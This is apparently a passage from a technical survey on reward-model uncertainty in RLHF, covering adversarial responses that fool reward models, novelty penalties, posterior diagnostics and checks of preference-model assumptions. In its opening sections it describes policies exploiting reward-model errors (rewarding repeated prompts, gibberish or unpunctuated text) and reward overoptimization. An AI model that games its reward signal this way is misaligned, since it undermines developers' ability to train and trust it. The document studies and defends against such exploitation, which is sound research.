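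Adv-RM also worked against three leading reward models of the time. Human judges agreed that the reward model had scored the worse response higher in 100 percent of cases for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83 percent for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79 percent for a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The smaller Nemotron model rewarded gibberish in the middle of long text, and the larger one rewarded text without punctuation.

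On ordinary responses, the correlation between the proxies' disagreement and the gold score was only −0.05, so a penalty on disagreement would mostly add noise. On Adv-RM's responses, the correlation was −0.70, partly because the search had selected them for a low score from the second model, which can recognize bad text. Unusually large disagreement may therefore deserve a penalty even where small differences don't. But disagreement alone was a poor guide to errors, since the search had a strict success rate of only 16 percent when it weighted the two models equally, compared with 93 percent for the full method on the same prompts.

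Bukharin and colleagues repair a reward model by pairing each adversarial response with an ordinary one, labeling the ordinary one as preferred, and retraining on about 1,000 such pairs. After two rounds, the search for adversarial responses no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the repaired models improved for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell, although their best quality was only slightly higher. The process takes about three times as much compute as standard RLHF.

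The search only finds responses that the second reward model scores poorly, so, as the paper acknowledges, it can't find errors that both models share. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no errors remain, especially after training on examples from the same search.

### Penalizing novelty directly

A developer with only one reward model can penalize unfamiliar responses without estimating a posterior. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) adapt an idea from reinforcement learning, where an agent gets a bonus for visiting states it can't predict. They subtract the prediction error from the reward instead of adding it.

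Their method takes the internal features that a frozen reward model computes for a response, and trains a second network to predict those features. The second network sees up to 5,000 responses that the policy wrote to training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. It should then predict familiar responses well and strange ones badly. If T is the vector of features and P the prediction, the pessimistic reward is

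reward − λ‖P − T‖²

The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and a response counted as good if its final answer was correct. The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of samples, and then the accuracy with 512 samples.

| Response chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Novelty penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
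| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and the combination did best. Yu and colleagues say that accuracy rose steadily with the number of samples, but their table shows a final drop of 1.5 points. On the harder math problems of MATH-500 and the varied reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard, the penalty worked best without the reward model's scores. This shows that typical responses were correct more often than those the reward model scored highly. It is weaker evidence that the penalty can correct a reward model's scores, since including the scores made the results worse.

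Part of the benefit came from formatting. The prompt told the policy to put its final answer after a special marker, but the reward model often preferred long explanations that omitted the marker. The penalty favored responses that followed the instruction, as most of the policy's responses presumably did. A simple rule could also reject answers without the marker, so comparing the two would show how much the penalty adds.

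The penalty also measures how unusual a response is for the policy, which may differ from how unusual it is in the preference data. If the policy rarely uses a style, the penalty would count that style as unusual even if the reward model had been trained on thousands of comparisons involving it.

How the second network generalizes matters as much as how well it fits. The most elaborate versions had about half the prediction error of the simpler ones but led to lower final accuracy, at 78 to 80 percent instead of 81 to 82 percent. Yu and colleagues think the elaborate networks also learned to predict the features of strange responses. The penalty was much less useful when it used a random network's features instead of the reward model's. With the best setting of λ, final accuracy was 75 percent, compared with 81 percent for the reward model's features.

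### The idealized theory

Yu and colleagues also prove that their penalty helps in a simplified setting where each response is a list of normally distributed features. The true reward is a weighted sum of the familiar features. The learned reward weights those features correctly but also gives weight to unfamiliar features that don't affect quality.

Suppose one unfamiliar feature contributes as much variance to the score as true quality does. This is the earlier example of quality plus independent noise. With 1,000 responses, the quality of the best response averages 3.24, and the quality of the highest-scoring response averages 2.29.

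Subtracting the absolute value of the noise from each score gives a penalized score that can never exceed the true quality. For the best response, the penalized score is lower than the true quality by √(2/π), or 0.80, on average. The response with the highest penalized score is therefore at most 0.80 worse than the best on average, for any number of responses. At 1,000 responses, its average quality is at least 2.44. The best response's quality keeps growing with the number of responses, so the fraction lost approaches zero.

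Under the theory's assumptions, ordinary best-of-n keeps improving as n grows, though more slowly than it could, so the theory does not reproduce the problem that the method addresses in the experiments. The theory also favors the penalty by assuming that the reward model makes no errors about familiar features and that unfamiliar features never improve a response.

### When novelty is a fair stand-in for error

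Novelty is a reasonable substitute for error if the reward model is accurate on familiar responses, usually scores unfamiliar ones too high, and has features that distinguish the two. Penalizing novelty also does little harm if good responses can look ordinary. This is largely true of grade-school math, where a correct solution can use standard steps and a fixed format. It is not true of short stories, and the penalty would favor the most conventional plot.

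Measuring novelty also misses the reward model's errors on responses similar to the training data, such as a learned preference for confident wrong answers. If such answers are common in the preference data, a penalty on novelty could even push the policy toward them.

The cost of the penalty depends on how often an unfamiliar, high-scoring response is really good. Suppose a familiar answer is worth 1, and the reward model predicts 3 for each unfamiliar one. A fraction p of the unfamiliar answers are worth 3 and the rest are worth −1, so choosing one gives an average of

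3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

This is greater than 1 when p is above 50 percent. A penalty large enough to rule out every unfamiliar answer therefore helps on average when p is below 50 percent and hurts when p is above it. With human labels on 100 unfamiliar, high-scoring answers, the developer could estimate p with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The developer would need new labels as the policy changes, because further optimization may raise the share of overrated answers and retraining the reward model may lower it.

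## Checking that the posterior was computed correctly

An uncertainty estimate can be too low for two reasons. The assumptions may be wrong, in which case even the exact posterior is misleading, as it was for the infinitely wide networks that D'Angelo and Henning studied. Or the assumptions may be fine, but the software computes something other than the posterior they imply. Bayesian statisticians check the assumptions and the computation separately because fixing one doesn't fix the other. It makes sense to check the computation first, because until it is right, a bad result is weak evidence about the assumptions.

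### When samplers have converged

The most trusted way to compute a posterior is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves through the possible parameter values in random steps. In the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Statisticians can rarely guarantee how long that takes, so they run several chains from different starting points and compare them.

The usual comparison is a statistic called R-hat. For some quantity, such as the difference between two responses' rewards, let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance of the chains' averages. For long chains,

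R-hat = √(1 + V/W)

R-hat is close to 1 when the chains agree. Software first splits each chain in half, so that R-hat also rises when a chain is still drifting and its two halves differ. If four chains each have a variance of 1, and three of them average 0 while the fourth averages 1, R-hat is 1.10, close to the traditional limit of 1.1. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) recommends a limit of 1.01 and at least four chains. The chains in this example would fail that limit even if the fourth were off by only a third of a standard deviation.

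The traditional R-hat misses chains that have the right average but badly understate the uncertainty, which matters a great deal for a pessimistic reward. If one chain has the right average but only a third of the right variance, V is zero and R-hat is 1. An improved version replaces the draws with ranks and repeats the comparison on each draw's distance from the median, which exposes the difference in spread.

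Agreement between chains isn't enough if each chain contains little information. Neighboring draws resemble each other, so statisticians calculate an effective sample size,

number of draws / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …))

where ρ₁ is the correlation between neighboring draws, ρ₂ the correlation between draws two steps apart, and so on. If these correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and onward in the same proportion, they add up to 9, and 4,000 draws are worth about 210 independent ones. Vehtari and colleagues ask for more than 400. They also recommend a separate figure for the tails, where chains can converge more slowly. A developer who uses a low quantile of the posterior as the pessimistic reward needs the figure for the tails.

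### Testing an approximation without a sampler

Laplace and variational methods give a formula instead of chains, so there is nothing for R-hat to compare. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, proposed a check for such approximations. It draws parameters θ from the approximation q and calculates

importance ratio = prior(θ) × likelihood(θ) / q(θ)

The numerator of each ratio is proportional to the posterior, so the ratios are all equal if q is exact. If q is too narrow, an occasional draw from its tails gets an enormous ratio. The check fits a curve to the largest ratios and reports k-hat, which measures how heavy their tail is. Yao and colleagues consider an approximation good if k-hat is below 0.5, usable up to 0.7 and unreliable above that. The 0.7 limit is now slightly stricter for small samples. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*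 (2026) gives it as the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(S) for S draws, which is 0.67 for 1,000 draws.

For a normal posterior, if the approximation has the right center but its standard deviation is a fraction a of the correct one, then k is exactly 1 − a². An approximation with half the correct standard deviation therefore has k = 0.75, but an estimate of k from 1,000 draws is noisy and can fall on either side of the limit. An approximation that is too wide passes because the ratios have an upper bound.

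The check becomes very strict when there are thousands of parameters. Suppose an approximation understates the variance of each of 4,096 independent weights by 5 percent. Each standard deviation is then only 2.5 percent too small, which hardly matters for a penalty. But the errors multiply across weights in the importance ratio. The logarithm of that ratio has a standard deviation of about 2.3, and k-hat would probably exceed 0.7. A high k-hat for a reward model's weights is therefore weak evidence that the model's uncertainties about rewards are wrong.

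A low k-hat can mislead too. Yao and colleagues describe a posterior with 80 percent of its probability near 0 and 20 percent near 3. An approximation that covers only the first peak gets the same ratio for almost every draw, so k-hat is about zero. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) describes an approximation with a k-hat of 0.40 that was less accurate than another with 0.55. In penalized regression, *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) found no clear link between k-hat and prediction error, and high k-hat values occurred with intervals that were too wide.

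*A Targeted Accuracy Diagnostic for Variational Approximations* (2023) suggests a more direct test, which starts many short MCMC chains at draws from the approximation and measures how much a chosen quantity changes. For a reward model, the quantity could be the standard deviation of one reward difference. If that standard deviation clearly changes, the approximation's estimate of it was wrong by at least about the size of the change.

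### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration works with any method that produces posterior draws, and it shows what kind of error the method makes. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, draw true parameters from the prior, simulate a dataset from them and run the inference method on it. The rank of a true value is the number of the L posterior draws that fall below it. Repeating the process many times gives a histogram of ranks.

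If the computation is correct, the true value's rank among the L posterior draws is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to L. This is because the true value and the dataset come from the model's joint distribution, so given the dataset, the true value is another draw from the posterior.

When the stated posterior is too narrow, the rank histogram is U-shaped because the true value often lies outside most of the draws. When the posterior is too wide, the ranks bunch in the middle. A sloped histogram means the estimates are biased. Correlated MCMC draws also produce spikes at the ends, so the analyst first has to thin the chains to their effective sample size.

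Talts and colleagues used this method to show that an automated variational method drastically underestimated the slope in a simple linear regression. They also found that a method based on Laplace approximations was slightly biased in a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. They attribute the bias to yes-or-no data with few positive cases, which contain little information. Preference labels are also yes-or-no data, so a Laplace approximation may be similarly biased where comparisons are few or nearly unanimous.

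If only the parameters are ranked, a method that ignores the data and returns the prior will pass, because the true value and the draws then come from the same distribution. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, therefore also rank the likelihood, which is the probability of the simulated data under each set of parameters. In a small example, a handful of simulations were enough to expose a method that returned the prior this way. About 20 were enough when a method ignored one of three data points. When it ignored one of 20, the likelihood of the full dataset showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations.

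Ranking only individual weights can also miss errors in the correlations between them. In the earlier example where length and detail always rise together, an approximation could give each weight its correct standard deviation of 0.71 but omit the strong negative correlation between the two. The ranks for each weight would look fine, but if one response had one more unit of both length and detail than another, the stated standard deviation of their reward difference would be 1.01 instead of 0.20. A developer should therefore rank reward differences, which combine many weights, as well as the weights themselves.

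### The procedure for a last-layer reward model

For a Bayesian last layer on frozen features, refitting is cheap enough to do hundreds of times. The check goes as follows.

1. Keep the real response pairs and their features, but set the labels aside.
2. Draw a weight vector θ from the prior.
3. Simulate a label for each pair, choosing the first response with probability σ(θ·Δz), where Δz is the difference between the two responses' features.
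4. Run the usual training code on the simulated labels.
5. Draw 99 weight vectors from the posterior that the code reports. For each of a few test pairs, count how many of them give a smaller reward difference than θ does. Rank the likelihood of the simulated labels in the same way.
6. Repeat, and plot a histogram for each test pair and one for the likelihood.

Keeping the real pairs is legitimate because the model describes only how labels arise for given responses. *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks* (Sennhenn-Reulen, 2025) does the same in regression, simulating new outcomes for the real inputs and checking quantities calculated from the parameters. The test pairs can come from outside the preference data. Some should compare a response that optimization selected with an ordinary one, because the penalty matters most for those comparisons.

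This check can catch shortcuts like the one in *RewardUQ*, which omits the weights p(1 − p) from the precision matrix H to save computation. These weights never exceed 0.25, so where the data dominate the prior, omitting them makes the stated precision at least four times the correct value and the stated standard deviation at most half the correct value, before any rescaling.

The table uses the earlier example, with 100 comparisons between responses that differ in length but not in citations, and a prior precision of 1. It shows the share of ranks that fall in the lowest or highest 5 percent, which should total 10 percent. The figures come from a normal approximation, not from an experiment on a real reward model.

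| Posterior under test | Pair differing in length | Pair differing in citations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 10% | 10% |
| Weights omitted | 45% | 10% |
| Weights omitted, standard deviations doubled | 14% | 0.1% |

Without the weights, the ranks for length pile up at both ends, and 20 simulations would usually be enough to notice this. More preference data would not help, because the stated and correct standard deviations shrink together. No comparison bears on citations, so their stated posterior is correctly still the prior and their ranks look perfect, which means a developer who tested only unfamiliar pairs would miss the fault.

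Doubling every standard deviation roughly corrects the uncertainty about length but makes the uncertainty about citations twice as large as it should be. A penalty tuned this way would be too large for unfamiliar responses relative to familiar ones.

### Starting from the real labels

Data simulated from the prior may be quite unlike the real data. If a wide prior gives reward differences a standard deviation of 10, for example, then more than 95 percent of simulated raters would choose the same response on 77 percent of pairs. Real raters agree far less often. Inference could therefore fail on the simulated labels and work on the real ones, or the reverse.

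*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from the posterior given the real data. For a last-layer reward model, this means drawing θ from that posterior, simulating a second label for every pair, and refitting to the real and simulated labels together. If the computation is correct, θ is again equally likely to have any rank among draws from the refitted posterior.

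One test compared two mathematically equivalent ways of writing the same statistical model. Ordinary simulation-based calibration found no problem with either version after 500 runs. The new method, which starts from an observed dataset, used 500 runs per dataset and showed that the second version gave distorted results for one dataset and the first version did for another. In a predator-prey model, ordinary calibration indicated a possible fault that was absent near the real data. The new method was also faster for this model, completing 500 runs in 2.5 hours, while ordinary calibration took 6.5 hours to complete 250.

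The first draw of θ comes from the method being tested, which might hide a fault. Säilynoja and colleagues argue that a faulty method is very unlikely to stay consistent with itself as data are added. The example with the omitted weights supports this, though the signal is weaker because the overconfident posterior draws θ too close to its center. If the 100 real labels split evenly, about 29 percent of the ranks for length fall in the outer tenth. That is still easy to see, but a subtler fault could go undetected.

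### Comparisons with long-run sampling

Refitting a whole network hundreds of times is impractical for a large reward model, so the best evidence about approximations that cover more than the last layer comes from an experiment on small networks. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate form of MCMC, on 512 specialized processors. Collecting 720 draws for one image classifier took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

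The chains' predictions agreed much better than their weights did. R-hat was below 1.1 for 91 percent of the predicted probabilities on images and 98 percent on movie reviews, but it was very large for some individual weights. This is a good reason to compute R-hat on rewards rather than weights, since many different weight settings can give the same rewards. Because 1.1 is the looser limit, even this reference may differ somewhat from the exact posterior.

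Methods that use less compute predicted well, but their predictive distributions differed from the long-run results. Ensembles came about as close to those results as a standard stochastic-gradient sampler, and closer than variational inference with independent weights. This is encouraging for ensembles of separately trained models, but reward models usually share pretraining, and the ensemble members in this experiment didn't. In a two-dimensional slice of the posterior, draws from a single chain fell in three peaks that seemed separate. A Laplace approximation around one solution would miss most of that variety.

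Measuring calibration on held-out data did not reveal these differences. Most methods had similar calibration errors on images, and variational inference was particularly well calibrated on one dataset, even though its predictions were further from the long-run results than the ensemble's. *RewardUQ* also relies on held-out comparisons. Good results on them don't show that an estimator is close to the posterior, and bad results could come from either the model or the computation.

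Running MCMC for a long time is feasible for a last layer with a few thousand weights. A developer can then compare the Laplace approximation's standard deviations for chosen reward differences with those from MCMC.

### Cold posteriors

Statisticians would normally expect a more accurate posterior to predict better. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) reported the opposite. Careful sampling gave worse predictions than ordinary training, and deliberately sharpening the posterior improved them. The sharpened version, a cold posterior, is

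(prior × likelihood)^(1/T), rescaled to a total probability of 1

with a temperature T below 1. For a normal posterior, this multiplies every standard deviation by √T, so a temperature of 0.25 halves them all.

Izmailov and colleagues found little evidence for the effect. On movie reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and likelihood of the temperatures they tried. They traced the earlier result largely to data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images. The effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off. Augmentation gives the model more data than is reflected in the likelihood, so some sharpening may be reasonable when it is used.

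The effect does appear elsewhere. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that Bayesian agents learning to play small arcade games did better at lower temperatures.

When raters split evenly, omitting the weights has the same effect on H as counting every label four times. This might improve held-out predictions, but that wouldn't justify using the resulting posterior for a pessimistic reward, because held-out predictions mostly concern familiar responses and the pessimistic reward depends on the uncertainty about unfamiliar ones. For example, cooling the whole posterior to T = 0.25 would cut the standard deviation for citations from 1 to 0.5, even though no rater had said anything about them. If a cold posterior predicts better, the developer can use it for the predicted reward and keep the original posterior for the penalty.

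### Errors that simulated labels can't reveal

All of these checks assume the model is correct. R-hat and k-hat concern the posterior the model implies, and the labels in simulation-based calibration come from the model itself. A badly wrong reward model can therefore still produce perfect results.

The check can't detect the problem with the legal responses that cite invented cases. The features don't record whether a case exists, so every simulated rater is indifferent between two responses that differ only in that respect. The reward model reports no uncertainty about the difference between the two rewards, which is correct for the simulated raters. Real lawyers would strongly prefer the response with real cases, but the check doesn't use their preferences. It also misses systematic disagreement among real raters, because the simulated raters all share one reward function.

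Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, measured how often such checks catch faults in ordinary statistical programs. They built 200 programs that ran without errors but were faulty, for example because they assumed a noise distribution that didn't suit the data. Without a known correct program for comparison, a combination of sampler diagnostics, simulation-based calibration and comparisons with the real data caught 62 percent of them and wrongly flagged 2 percent of correct programs. Standard software tests caught none. Adding a comparison with a known correct program raised the figure to 88 percent, but nobody has a known correct reward model. Simulation-based calibration on its own could not detect a mismatch between the model and the data. The most useful single check was how well a program predicted real data it had not been fitted to.

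## Checking the preference model's assumptions against data

A developer can test the preference model's assumptions by checking whether the fitted model could plausibly have produced the labels that real raters gave. Simulation-based calibration can't show whether those assumptions are true.

Statisticians test a model's assumptions with posterior predictive checks, in which they simulate new data from the fitted model and look for features of the real data that the simulations don't reproduce. Researchers appear not to have tried these checks on reward models, although several groups have tested whether preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model in particular ways.

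### How the check works

Rubin (1984) argued in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* that Bayesian statisticians need frequency calculations as well as Bayes's theorem. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996) further developed one such method, posterior predictive checking, in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*. For preference data, the method works as follows.

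1. Choose a statistic T, which is a number calculated from the labels, such as how often raters chose the longer response.
2. Draw a reward function from the posterior.
3. Simulate a label for every real pair, using the preference probabilities that this reward function implies.
4. Calculate T from the simulated labels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about a thousand times, and see where the real value of T falls among the simulated ones.

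The posterior predictive p-value is the share of simulated values at least as large as the real one. A p-value near 0 or 1 means the model rarely produces data like the real data in this respect. Gelman and colleagues recommend plotting the values too, because a plot shows how large the discrepancy is.

With an ensemble, step 2 means picking one member at random and using it for the whole simulated dataset, as *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* (Gopal, 2021) explains. With dropout, it means keeping the same units switched off for every pair. Picking a new member for each pair would let the members' errors average out, so the simulated datasets would be too similar.

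Gopal also shows that a correct model can have a calibration error above zero. Suppose outcomes are normal with variance 1 around an unknown mean, and the model's distribution for that mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. If the mean is really 0.5, only 31 percent of outcomes fall below the model's median, however much data the developer collects. A mean of 0.5 is plausible under the model's distribution, so this result is not evidence against the model. The fair test uses calibration error as the statistic T and compares its value on the real data with its values on the simulated data.

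### Raters who split into two groups

Suppose 500 raters each compare 20 pairs of answers, and each pair has one brief answer and one detailed one of otherwise equal quality. Seventy percent of the raters always choose the brief answer, and the rest always choose the detailed one.

The Bradley-Terry model fits only one number here, the difference in reward between brief and detailed answers. The best fit is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With 10,000 labels, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.02, and it shrinks further with more labels. The table compares the real data with the range that contains about 95 percent of simulated datasets.

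| Statistic | Simulated data | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all choices that were brief | 0.69 to 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Standard deviation of that share between raters | 0.096 to 0.109 | 0.46 |
| Raters who made the same choice all 20 times | 0 to 2 | 500 |

The overall share passes, but the other two statistics fail badly. Under the model, every rater has a 70 percent chance of choosing the brief answer each time, so a rater's share over 20 labels should have a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 0.10. In the real data, each rater's share is either 0 or 1, which gives √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.46.

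The overall share was bound to pass, because training chooses the reward difference that reproduces it. The same is true of any statistic that the fit matches directly. If y is 1 when the rater chose the first response and 0 otherwise, p is the predicted probability of that choice, and Δz is the difference in features, then at the best fit

Σ (y − p)Δz = 0

apart from the small effect of the prior. A developer therefore learns more from statistics that training did not match.

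### Certainty about the closest wrong answer

No rater in the example has a reward difference of 0.85. The posterior concentrates there because that value brings the model's predictions as close as possible to the real choices. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that under mild conditions, the posterior of a misspecified model approaches a normal distribution that narrows around the parameter value that minimizes the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's. Wang and Blei, in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, prove that variational approximations center on the same value, so using one doesn't help.

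The posterior can also have the wrong width. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a model that assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is σ². The posterior's intervals are then too narrow by a factor of σ, and if σ is large they almost never contain the right value.

For the split raters, the stated standard deviation is too small by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. The model treats all 10,000 labels as independent, but each rater's 20 labels give the same information as one, so there are effectively 500. The correct standard deviation for the reward difference is 0.10 instead of 0.02, and the stated 95 percent intervals contain the best-fitting value only 34 percent of the time.

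When a preference model's assumptions are wrong, its best fit to one kind of comparison can predict another kind badly. Suppose that when two answers are equally long, every rater has a 70 percent chance of choosing the friendlier one. The model then gives friendliness a reward of 0.85, the same as brevity, so it predicts that raters will split evenly between a brief, curt answer and a detailed, friendly one. But these raters always decide by length when the lengths differ, and 70 percent of them would choose the shorter answer.

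*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if the Bradley-Terry model can't represent the true preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution of responses that people compare. A developer who collects new comparisons of responses from an optimized policy may therefore find that the rewards for older responses change, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

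### Using the same data twice

An ordinary posterior predictive check fits the model to the data, simulates data from the fitted model, and compares the simulations with the original data. The fit pulls the simulations toward the real values, which makes the check too lenient. *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) demonstrates this with a regression that has 100 coefficients and only 50 observations. When the prior allowed very large coefficients, the model overfitted badly but still passed the ordinary check, although it failed a check against new data. Reward models have far more parameters than this regression, so a check on their training labels could be similarly lenient.

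The usual solution is to fit the model to part of the data and calculate the statistic on the rest. Dutta and Moran (2026) note in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* that this check is calibrated under standard conditions, meaning that a correct model fails at the 5 percent level about 5 percent of the time.

In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, Gelman (2014) disputes that the ordinary check has a calibration problem. The p-value is the probability that replicated data would be more extreme than the real data, and Gelman says it can be read directly as such. Both sides can accept that a clear failure is strong evidence of misfit. They disagree about how strongly a pass supports the model, and a pass on the held-out version is more informative.

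With preference data, the result depends on how the developer splits the labels. If half of each rater's labels go into each part, both parts contain exactly 70 percent brief choices, and the model again passes the check on the overall share. If the developer instead fits the model to 250 raters and tests it on the other 250, the shares in the two groups differ by more than the model predicts. The same statistic that could not fail before then fails about 66 percent of the time at the 5 percent level.

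That still leaves a one in three chance of missing an enormous violation. Li and Huggins (2022) explain why in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*. If a model can match a statistic's average, a held-out check detects the problem only when the real data vary more than the model predicts, and the chance of detection may never approach 100 percent. They propose combining checks from several splits, which makes the chance of detection approach 100 percent as the data grow. In this example, the variation between raters is a better statistic to check because the model fails that check with either kind of split.

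### Statistics suited to preferences

Gelman and colleagues consider practically every model wrong, so the statistics for checking a model should reflect what the analyst will use it for. For a reward model, the most useful statistics therefore concern features that a policy can push to extremes, such as response length, and assumptions that the model relies on when it ranks new responses.

The Bradley-Terry model puts all responses on one scale, so it can't represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If these preferences are equally strong, the model has to predict a 50 percent preference rate for every pair, as *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) points out. Such cycles can arise even when every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them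 B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Some cycles will appear by chance. If three responses are equally good and each pair gets one label, the labels form a cycle 25 percent of the time. This falls to 13 percent if the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and to less than half a percent if they are 0, 3 and 6. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) shows that with evenly spaced rewards, nearly all cycles involve responses of similar rank. In that case, the number of cycles grows only linearly with the number of responses, while the number of possible triples grows cubically. A raw count of cycles is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with counts from simulated labels.

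With many labels per pair, the developer can check more directly by adding the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each is a difference in reward, so they add up to zero. If 70 percent of labels favor each of these preferences, the sum is 2.54. With 100 labels per pair, the standard error is about 0.38, so the violation would be obvious. If only 55 percent favor each, the sum is 0.60, which would be hard to tell from chance.

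In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) develop tests based on cycles for comparisons with numerical outcomes, such as the margin of a win. They report that these tests detect violations much better than classical tests when the number of items is fixed, and they found substantial cyclic preferences in real data.

Language models used as judges have the same problem. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a weaker requirement that the Bradley-Terry model also implies. For example, if A beats B 70 percent of the time and B beats C 60 percent of the time, A should beat C at least 70 percent of the time. The models' choices violated this kind of requirement in nearly all the tests, by more than sampling noise could explain. This result is a reason to run the check on labels from AI judges, but it doesn't show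 how often human raters violate the requirement.

**Win rate by length difference.** A steady preference for longer answers doesn't violate the Bradley-Terry model, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists length bias among the model's limitations. A positive weight on length can represent such a preference, but the model fails when the effect of length has a shape it can't represent.

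Suppose length is the only feature, and there are 1,000 comparisons at each of three length differences. The best-fitting weight is about 0.12 per 100 words.

| Extra words in the longer response | Raters who chose it | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 53% |
| 200 | 66% | 56% |
| 400 | 55% | 62% |

Sampling noise is only about 1.6 percentage points per row, so all three rows fail. A developer who checked only the average length advantage of preferred responses would find no problem, because the fit matches this average directly, making it 43 words in both the real and the simulated data. A policy trained on this reward would keep adding words, although the real win rate is already falling at 400.

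A large network can learn a curved effect of length, so it may pass this check. The developer can repeat the check for other features that a policy might exaggerate, such as the number of lists or how confident the answer sounds.

**Variation between raters.** To check ordinary preference data for groups of raters with different preferences, a developer can calculate how often each rater chose the longer response, take the standard deviation across raters, and compare it with the same statistic from simulated labels. The simulation should give each rater the same pairs as in the real data, because raters who saw different pairs would differ even if they shared one reward function.

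This check needs rater identifiers and several labels per rater, so developers who discard the identifiers before training can't run it. If each of 10,000 raters labels one pair, a population split 70 to 30 produces the same distribution of data as one in which everyone has a 70 percent chance of choosing the brief answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a more general proof that pairwise choices can't identify the types of rater in a mixed population, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. The split in the example is visible only because each rater makes the same kind of choice 20 times.

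### When the prior and the data disagree

A model's prior can also be wrong. Suppose the prior gives reward differences a standard deviation of 0.2, which implies that for 95 percent of pairs, between 40 and 60 percent of raters prefer the first response. Now suppose that for one pair, 45 of 50 raters prefer the first response. The posterior peaks at a preference of 63 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 55 to 70 percent. The interval is fairly narrow but excludes the 90 percent in the data. Statisticians call this a prior-data conflict.

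A prior predictive check can reveal the conflict. It works like a posterior predictive check but draws the reward functions from the prior. Here, a result as lopsided as 45 out of 50 would occur less than once in 100,000 simulations. The documentation for Stan, a program for Bayesian modeling, recommends looking at extreme results to find priors that are too strong, too weak or in the wrong place.

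Gelman and colleagues object that the check can reject a harmless prior. In their example, 100 measurements have an average of 5.1 and a maximum of 8.1, and the prior only restricts the mean to between −100,000 and 100,000. A maximum as small as 8.1 is very surprising under this prior, but the data determine the mean so well that the prior hardly affects the result. The posterior predictive check gives an unremarkable p-value of 15 percent. This objection is weaker for reward models, because the data don't override the prior on unfamiliar responses, where a pessimistic reward depends most on the uncertainty.

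A developer can measure the prior's influence by power-scaling, which raises the prior to a power slightly above or below 1 and recalculates the posterior. Doing the same to the likelihood measures the data's influence. The developer can usually estimate both effects by reweighting existing posterior draws, without refitting the model. The table uses a power of 2 to make the effects easy to see. The last two rows come from the earlier example with 100 comparisons that differ in length but not in citations.

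| Quantity | Original | Prior squared | Likelihood squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted preference for the pair above | 63% | 58% | 69% |
| Standard deviation for length | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Standard deviation for citations | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |

The prediction for the pair moves toward 50 percent when the prior gets more weight and toward 90 percent when the data do, which indicates that the prior and the data conflict. The uncertainty about length comes almost entirely from the data, but the uncertainty about citations comes entirely from the prior, so these 100 comparisons can't be used to check whether it is right.

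Power-scaling works for a Bayesian last layer or a Laplace approximation because their priors have a formula. An ensemble of fine-tuned networks has no such formula, so the developer can only change the architecture, pretraining or training settings and retrain.

### Giving the data less weight

One remedy for an overconfident posterior is to temper it, which means raising the likelihood to a power λ between 0 and 1:

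tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^λ

The tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior when λ = 1 and the prior when λ = 0. Tempering usually widens the posterior, whereas the cold posteriors described earlier are narrower than the ordinary posterior.

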